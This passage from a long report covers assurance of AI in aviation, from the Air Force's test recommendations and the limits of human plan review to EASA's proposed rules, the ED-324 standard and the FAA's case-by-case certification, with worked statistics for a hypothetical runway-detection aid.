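The committee wanted testing to continue after a system enters service. Aircraft programmes traditionally separate the developers' tests from later trials by operational crews, but this division no longer works when engineers retrain a model every few weeks. The committee also recommended instruments that track performance in use, and teams that attack AI systems to find their weaknesses. A deployed model will inevitably meet conditions missing from its training data, as Blatt (2023) writes in *U.S. Department of the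 Air Force Must Invest in Artificial Intelligence Development*. This had already happened to Simpson's recogniser two years earlier.

The committee's main organisational proposal was a test "champion", a general or senior civilian with authority across the Air and Space Forces. The committee welcomed the existing post of chief of AI test and operations, which Tucker Hamilton held when he told the "rogue drone" story, but judged that the post did not carry enough authority.

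The DASH experiments meet part of what the committee asked for, because operators and developers work side by side and Air Force researchers record the crews' workload and performance. But a two-week trial with unclassified data is not a standard test that a system must pass. In April 2025, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that Jack Shanahan, the Pentagon's first AI chief, still thought the military would have to overhaul how it tests technology. According to CDO Magazine's *US Air Force to Launch AI Center of Excellence* (2025), the Air Force was setting up an AI centre to move prototypes into use faster and expected the centre to be fully operational by mid-2026.

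In April, the Department of the Air Force (2026) published an AI strategy that makes speed the first priority and calls for a move from "deliberate experimentation" to use across the whole service. The department also promises fallback mechanisms, shared facilities for testing models and faster validation methods, but leaves the details to a later implementation plan. Faster testing is valuable if it allows more tests under varied conditions before each release, but it would be dangerous if it only gave testers less time to find errors such as an infrared weapon assigned to a target obscured by cloud.

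### How much protection human approval gives

Claude concluded from DASH that, for the foreseeable future, a person must check the plans. An experienced officer can supply a condition the developers forgot, and a named person remains responsible for the decision. Ukrainian drone makers told Military Times that they leave the final decision to strike to an operator, to protect civilians.

How well this works depends on how many faulty plans the reviewer catches. If the software proposes a share b of faulty plans, and the reviewer catches a share r of those and rejects no good ones, then

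faulty share of approved plans = b × (1 − r) / (1 − b × r).

| Faulty plans proposed | Share the reviewer catches | Faulty share of approved plans |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 80% | 8% |
| 30% | 40% | 20% |
| 3% | 80% | 0.6% |
| 3% | 20% | 2.4% |
| 30% | 20% | 26% |

A good tool with an inattentive reviewer (fourth row) still gives better results than a poor tool with a careful one (first row), which is the best argument for accepting some loss of human attention as the software improves. The danger is that reviewers may stop looking closely at a tool that has long been 97 per cent reliable. If the weather or the enemy's behaviour then changes and the fault rate rises to 30 per cent, a quarter of the plans they approve will be faulty (last row).

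Speed makes careful review harder. Noema's *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling* blames failures between people and machines on the Air Force's obsession with tempo, and cites a goal of using AI to hit 1,000 targets an hour. If 20 people, the size of the Maven team, split the review of that many targets, each target would get 72 seconds of one person's time, about as long as the Patriot crew had. Quick approval is justified for a few urgent targets because delay can also lead to deaths, for example when a launcher fires before anyone strikes it. But a school or an office building on a list prepared in advance does not require such a fast decision.

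Major General Luke Cropsey, who ran the Air Force's command and control programmes, proposed restricting AI to narrow tasks at first. He argues in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI* that officers can then judge from experience whether its results are sensible. But AI offers the greatest gains on problems too large for anyone to judge this way, like those in the third DASH experiment.

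Conventional software can do some of the checking. A rule that rejects infrared weapons when cloud covers the target would catch the error in Claude's example every time, however tired the staff were. People could then concentrate on questions that no rule covers, ideally using information the planner did not have. JPL's engineers did this when they checked Claude's Mars routes against pictures from the rover.

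Commanders could also measure how often reviewers catch faulty plans by including plans with known faults in exercises. If reviewers caught 80 per cent of them at ten plans an hour but 20 per cent at fifty, the commander could use these results to set a safe limit on how many plans the staff approve per hour.

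## The European proposal and the ED-324 standard for certifying machine learning

An air force can test an AI adviser in exercises and set its own limits on how staff use it, but a civil aircraft maker has to convince a regulator. The established standards do not explain how to do that for a neural network. Two new documents address this problem, though neither was final in early December 2026. EASA published Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, a draft set of specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, on 10 November 2025. The joint committee behind the 2021 statement of concerns is writing ED-324, known at SAE International as ARP6983, which covers the engineering work.

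### The legal basis and the levels of AI

The EU's AI Act sets requirements for high-risk AI systems, including risk management, data governance, transparency and human oversight. Aviation authorities keep their own approval procedures, but Article 108 of the Act obliges the European Commission to take these requirements into account when it makes aviation rules. The commentary *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3* explains that a recent amendment added this duty to seven more articles of the EU's main aviation law. The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, according to ERTICO's *Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force* (2026). EASA presents NPA 2025-07 as its response to the Act.

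EASA sorts AI systems by how much they do without a person. EASA (2026) described four levels to a conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, an article in the training press, gives their subdivisions. The examples in the table are illustrative.

| Level | Division of work | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | AI gathers and analyses information with no link to a decision | Background analysis of flight data |
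| 1 | AI assists a person (1A), including with decisions (1B) | The Collins altitude adviser |
| 2 | AI decides or acts under human oversight, in cooperation (2A) or closer collaboration (2B) | A taxiing system that steers while the pilots supervise |
| 3 | AI acts with little or no human involvement; people can override it (3A) or cannot (3B) | An uncrewed aircraft whose learned software chooses the route |

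The level describes only the system's authority, so EASA also considers how severe a failure would be, as it does for conventional equipment.

The proposal covers data-driven systems, from basic assistance (Level 1) to human-AI teaming (Level 2). Its requirements cover AI assurance, human factors and ethics. AI assurance is the evidence that the system performs its function safely within a stated domain. The human factors requirements cover training, alerts, explanations and the means to override the system. EASA told the conference that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough, and the Patriot shoot-downs support this warning. The ethics requirements derive partly from the AI Act. Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* lists unfair bias, personal data, environmental impact and the risk that people lose skills they no longer practise.

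The proposal would not yet cover reinforcement learning, knowledge-based systems or hybrids of learning and logic, among which Waller includes large language models. It would therefore not apply to the methods behind the X-62A's agents, the Remote Agent or Claude's Mars routes, even if a civil manufacturer wanted to use them.

Bezzecchi and colleagues quote EASA as saying it will initially accept learned components only below design assurance levels A and B, the two most critical levels, and only if they are trained by supervised learning before they enter service. An applicant cannot claim a lower level for a network just because it is one part of a larger system. The ACAS Xu networks were trained by an acceptable method, but a system that prevents mid-air collisions would probably be too critical to qualify.

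### What has happened since November 2025

EASA planned a second proposal in 2026 to connect the general framework to the rules for aircraft design, air traffic control and other domains, according to the agency's announcement, as reproduced in Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA's first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open*. The second proposal had apparently not appeared by September 2026, when EASA listed only NPA 2025-07 among its AI deliverables. The first two notices of 2026 cover other subjects. EASA's *Notices of Proposed Amendment (NPAs)* lists NPA 2026-01 under aerodromes, and EASA's *NPA 2026-02* (2026) covers environmental protection. The second proposal could still be published in the autumn, but there is no evidence that it will be.

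EASA's *European Plan for Aviation Safety (EPAS)* (2026) schedules the first final decisions for 2027. Until then, the agency handles applications one by one, using special conditions based on its concept paper, a non-binding guide it has been expanding since 2021. Bezzecchi and colleagues expected the first formal approvals granted in this way at the end of 2025. Britain has taken a similar approach. The UK CAA's *UK Special Condition Trustworthiness of Machine Learning Based Systems* cites the first issue of EASA's paper as advisory material.

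In June, EASA (2026) released a draft third issue that adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and Level 3 systems, and accepted comments on it until 12 August. The draft shows applicants where the agency is heading, but it does not extend the scope of the November proposal.

### Taking a runway-detection aid through the process

EASA calls the engineering part learning assurance. It is planned work that gives enough confidence that developers have found and corrected errors in the learning process, and that the network meets its requirements on inputs it has not seen. Engineers usually draw conventional development as a V, with requirements and design descending on the left and the matching tests rising on the right. EASA adds a second V for the data and the model, making a W.

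Suppose a company wants to certify an aid that draws a box around the runway on a cockpit display during daytime approaches. The pilots still land by looking outside and using their normal instruments. EASA's concept paper includes worked examples of related but more ambitious systems, Daedalean's visual landing guidance system and Boeing's automatic taxiing system.

The safety assessment comes first. Wrong boxes matter more than missing ones because a box around a parallel taxiway might mislead a tired crew, whereas pilots who see no box are no worse off than in an aircraft without the aid. If the company can justify grading both failures as minor, the aid needs level D. A major grade means level C, and EASA will not yet accept an aid with a failure graded hazardous.

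Next, the company defines the operational design domain. It might state ranges for distance from the runway, sideways position, height, bank angle, the sun's height and direction, visibility and the condition of the runway surface. The domain also determines what the aid has to do at night or in fog. A blank display could mean that no runway is in the camera's view, that the camera has failed or that the conditions are outside the domain. The human factors requirements give the company a reason to show these cases differently.

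The data requirements follow from the domain. The company must specify how complete, accurate and representative the images have to be, who labels the runway in them, and how someone else checks the labels. It must also keep the training, validation and test sets independent. Splitting them by airport avoids the problem Brat's group had with neighbouring video frames.

Training takes place on the ground, and the company documents every stage from the raw images to the final weights. If the aid later misplaces a box, engineers can find out which images that version of the network was trained on. EASA prefers not to rely on the training software. The company has to qualify that software only if it wants to use the quality of the training as evidence. Otherwise the case depends on the finished, frozen model.

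The company verifies that model on the test images, then converts it for the aircraft's processor. It must then show that the conversion did not degrade the model. One way is to run the same images through both versions and set a limit on how far the corners of the box may move. Small differences can be harmful, as the Lockheed Martin team discovered in its simulated dogfights. If the company later changes the processor, it must work out which evidence to renew.

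A second round of verification covers the installed system, with the real camera, display and processing delay. A box that was accurate when the camera took the picture will be in the wrong place if it appears half a second later while the aircraft is rolling.

### Watching the aid in service

EASA expects organisations to define measurable performance indicators, detect deviations and keep records that investigators can use. For the runway aid, the company could compare each box with the runway's position according to satellite navigation and an airport database.

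The company then needs a rule for when to investigate. If the approved failure rate is one approach in 1,000 and the fleet flies 10,000 approaches a month, about 10 failures a month are normal. If the company investigates whenever there are 20 or more, chance alone will trigger an investigation in about three or four months out of 1,000. If the true rate tripled, this rule would have a 98 per cent chance of triggering an investigation in the first month. If the rate only doubled, the rule would miss it in any given month almost half the time, so the company should also watch the total over several months.

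The network is not allowed to learn in service. According to EASA's statements in Halldale, developers must train a new version offline and introduce it through a controlled, documented change. This rules out a network that gradually adapts to its errors, but it also means that the aircraft flies with the network the company tested. A monitor that only collects statistics cannot protect the flight on which the first failure occurs. Run-time assurance of the kind used on the X-62A is meant to provide that protection.

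### Evidence of generalisation and robustness

Generalisation is a network's ability to perform on new inputs as well as it did on the examples. EASA asks for a quantified bound on the difference. One way to get it is from the theory of learning. If training could have produced any of M different networks, then with n independent training examples the true error rate exceeds the measured one by at most

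√(ln(M/δ) / (2n)),

except with probability δ. A network with a million weights of 32 bits each has 2^32,000,000 possible settings, so ln M is about 22 million. Bringing the gap down to one percentage point would take some 110 billion training images. Refined versions of the theory give better figures, but this simple one is useless for a vision network of ordinary size.

A separate test set avoids the difficulty. Because the network is already fixed when the test begins, M is 1, and the formula becomes the kind of bound Pai used for the no-entry sign detector. With δ at one in 1,000, this bound requires only about 34,500 images. EASA expects both extensive testing and theoretical analysis, and supported a research project, MLEAP, to find practical methods.

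Both calculations assume that the images are independent and come from the conditions in which the aid will operate. For the runway aid, it is better to count approaches than images. If a flight hour contains one approach, the limit of one minor failure per 1,000 hours allows one failed approach in 1,000, and about 3,000 approaches without a failure would show that the aid meets this limit at the 95 per cent confidence level.

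Suppose the company flies those 3,000 approaches to 100 runways, 30 to each. If failures depend mainly on features of the runway, such as faded markings or a taxiway alongside, repeated approaches to the same runway add little information. The effective sample size is then closer to 100 than to 3,000. Even if the network never fails in the test, the company can conclude only that it fails on fewer than about 3 per cent of runways. A pilot who regularly flies to one of those runways would see the aid fail every time.

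Robustness means that a small change to a given input, such as in brightness, blur or sensor noise, should move the box only slightly. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* notes that EASA wants stable behaviour across the whole domain, including its edge and corner cases. Low sun would be an edge case for the aid, and low sun on a wet runway would be a corner case. With eight properties, each with a lowest and a highest value, there are 112 ways to combine two extremes and 256 ways to combine all eight, which is few enough to examine every one, at least in simulation.

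But a robust network can still be wrong. The version of TaxiNet that followed a painted strip off the runway might well have followed it just as steadily in slightly brighter light. The company therefore needs to know the correct answer for each altered image, as well as whether the output stayed the same.

### ED-324 between the existing standards

The EASA material leaves many engineering details open, and ED-324 is the industry's attempt to supply them. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation to the FAA, describes how the new standard fits between those already in use. ARP4754B still governs the system, including the assignment of requirements to a "machine learning constituent", which consists of one or more models and the processing of their data. ED-324 governs the development of that constituent. Once the model is ready, DO-178C applies to the software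 that runs it and DO-254 to the electronics.

This arrangement spares companies from replacing procedures they have used for decades. Its weak point is the handover from model to code. Following DO-178C can show that the code performs the specified multiplications, but not that the model's bounding box still falls on the runway. Bezzecchi and colleagues explain that engineers can assess whether the installed model matches the trained one only after integrating it into the larger system, so the check falls outside both standards' usual item-level tests.

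The first issue of ED-324 has much the same limits as EASA's initial policy. It covers supervised learning, with training that ends before the system enters service, for crewed and uncrewed aircraft and for air traffic systems, up to level C. It leaves out human factors and information security, so a company that follows it will still have to meet those parts of the European proposal by other means. A second issue is to add techniques such as reinforcement learning.

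Reaching agreement has been slow. A first ballot at SAE ended in April 2025 with about 1,800 comments, and EUROCAE opened its own consultation that August. The committee then aimed to publish in June 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114 Artificial Intelligence* now gives 31 December 2026 as the target and still marks the document as a draft, with a meeting due on 7 December. The companion report on use cases, once planned for the second quarter of 2026, has moved to June 2027, so even if the standard appears on time, companies will have to apply it for six months without the committee's worked examples.

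EASA has been uneasy about the timetable because it wants to draw on the standard in its own rules. Final decisions are scheduled for 2027, so another long delay to the standard would force the agency to wait or to finish its rules without it.

### The FAA's case-by-case approach

The FAA published a roadmap for AI safety assurance in 2024. It prefers to learn from individual products before writing general guidance, whereas EASA writes the guidance first and then applies it to products. The FAA keeps existing methods unless they are clearly inadequate and starts with low-risk functions. It also distinguishes "learned" AI, which no longer changes, from "learning" AI, which continues to change, and only learned AI is likely to be approved early. The FAA cautions against treating AI as a person, so that responsibility stays with the people who design it.

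The Collins altitude adviser was an early trial. Collins gave the FAA test results and a description of the network, its operational design domain, and its training data and procedure. They then agreed how this evidence could satisfy the existing rules and recorded the agreement in an issue paper, the document the FAA uses for novel cases. The adviser, a level D system, was deliberately chosen as an easy case. It takes numbers as input and replaces a known calculation, so engineers can compute the right answer for any test, whereas the runway aid has no such reference calculation.

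In later meetings with industry, the FAA described six characteristics that applicants should turn into requirements and then demonstrate on the deployed system. The right-hand column shows how they apply to the aid.

| Characteristic | What the company might have to show |
|---|---|
| Precision | How closely the boxes match the labelled runways in the data |
| Behaviour | Correct boxes inside the domain, and what the aid does outside it |
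| Expected error | An estimate of how often boxes will be wrong on new approaches |
| Level of confidence | A statistical measure of how good the network's output is |
| Sensitivity | How far a box moves when the image changes slightly |
| Data completeness | Images covering the full range of valid conditions |

Most of this evidence would also be useful in Europe, but the FAA objects that ED-324 emphasizes the development process instead of the evaluation of the finished product. Bezzecchi and colleagues, who work for two helicopter makers and Collins, fear that companies will have to certify the same network twice. They recommend that the agencies run joint pilot projects and accept each other's findings under an existing safety agreement.

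### What process evidence can and cannot show

The FAA's objection is serious, because a company can document its images, separate its test sets and trace every version of its network, and still produce a network that fails at one runway in fifty. The company's records would show that it worked carefully, but not how often the network fails.

Regulators accept the same gap in conventional software, where they can at least trace each requirement to code. They cannot trace requirements to a network's weights in this way, so process evidence for a network needs to come with measurements.

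The committee replies that ED-324 does include them, since it sets requirements for performance and data quality at the system level. The committee's presentation describes a deployed network as software that is either correct and qualified or incorrect and not qualified. "Correct" must here mean that the network's error rate stays within an accepted limit, because even a useful vision network will make some errors.

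The cap on criticality is the better defence. Ten test aircraft that each fly 1,000 hours a year could collect the 3,000 failure-free hours needed for a minor failure condition (level D) in less than four months, but the 300,000 hours needed for a major one (level C) would take them 30 years. A company can therefore check a level D network directly before it enters service. For a level C network, it has to rely on recordings and simulation, and a large fleet can confirm the results only afterwards. The FAA's choice of level D for its first trial looks sensible, and the committee's upper limit of C is about as high as measurement can reasonably support.

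### Describing a domain made of pictures

EASA asks for evidence that the operational design domain has no gaps. *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* (2026) reports that the agency suggests dividing the range of conditions into small cells and checking the data in each. The paper calls proving completeness a significant engineering hurdle when there are many properties.

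For example, dividing each of the runway aid's eight properties into five ranges gives 5^8, or 390,625, cells. Each approach passes through all five distance ranges, so 3,000 approaches could reach at most 15,000 cells, under 4 per cent of the total. Two more properties would raise the number of cells to almost 10 million. Some combinations cannot occur, and engineers can fill others with simulated images, though the runway-detector experiments showed the limits of such images. Engineers could also cover every pair of conditions instead of every full combination, but the Remote Agent's testers did this and so missed a problem that depended on three conditions.

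Even a full grid would contain only the properties somebody thought of. A domain for TaxiNet would surely have listed the time of day and the weather, but it is much less likely to have included a painted strip beside the runway.

In *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation*, Werner (2026) finds that developers receive no further guidance on how to define these domains, and proposes a standard table for describing them and a procedure for filling it in. This would make omissions easier for a reviewer to spot. The company can also narrow the domain, for instance to a list of tested runways. The aid would be less useful to pilots, but its limits would be clear, and the company could add runways as it gathered data.

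### Could the requirements keep out useful systems?

Digital Watch's *EU aviation regulator opens debate on AI oversight and safety* reports warnings that adapting to the framework may take significant investment, particularly from companies with limited resources. The framework could also reduce safety, because a safety assessment examines how often equipment fails and gives a manufacturer no direct credit for accidents that the equipment prevents. Passengers would be better off with the aid if it prevented ten approaches to the wrong runway for each one it caused.

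EASA accepts that some AI applications bring a demonstrable safety benefit, but insists that introducing AI must not lower safety expectations. To limit cost, it applies proportionality, requiring less evidence where less depends on the system. A tool used on the ground may need no qualification if people or other tools fully and independently verify its output. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) adds that the proposal should encourage "controlled experimentation with AI in lower-risk areas". The Collins project supports the view that a small, low-risk network can gain approval, although a large avionics company is better placed than a start-up to negotiate with a regulator.

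The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, wants stricter rules. It told Halldale that people must remain the sole decision-makers and that "black box" systems, whose processing nobody can understand or track, are unsuitable for safety-critical use. Applied literally, this would exclude every modern vision network, even one that only draws a box. In its guidance, EASA asks for as much explanation as the situation requires, and for additional safety measures where the network cannot be fully understood. That is reasonable for an aid the pilots can check by looking through the windscreen, but harder to defend at Level 2, where the system may act before anyone has understood why.

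The cap on criticality excludes some of the systems with the most to offer. The joint committee has not agreed on guidance for levels A and B, so a network whose failure could cause a catastrophe cannot be approved under ED-324, even if it might prevent many accidents.
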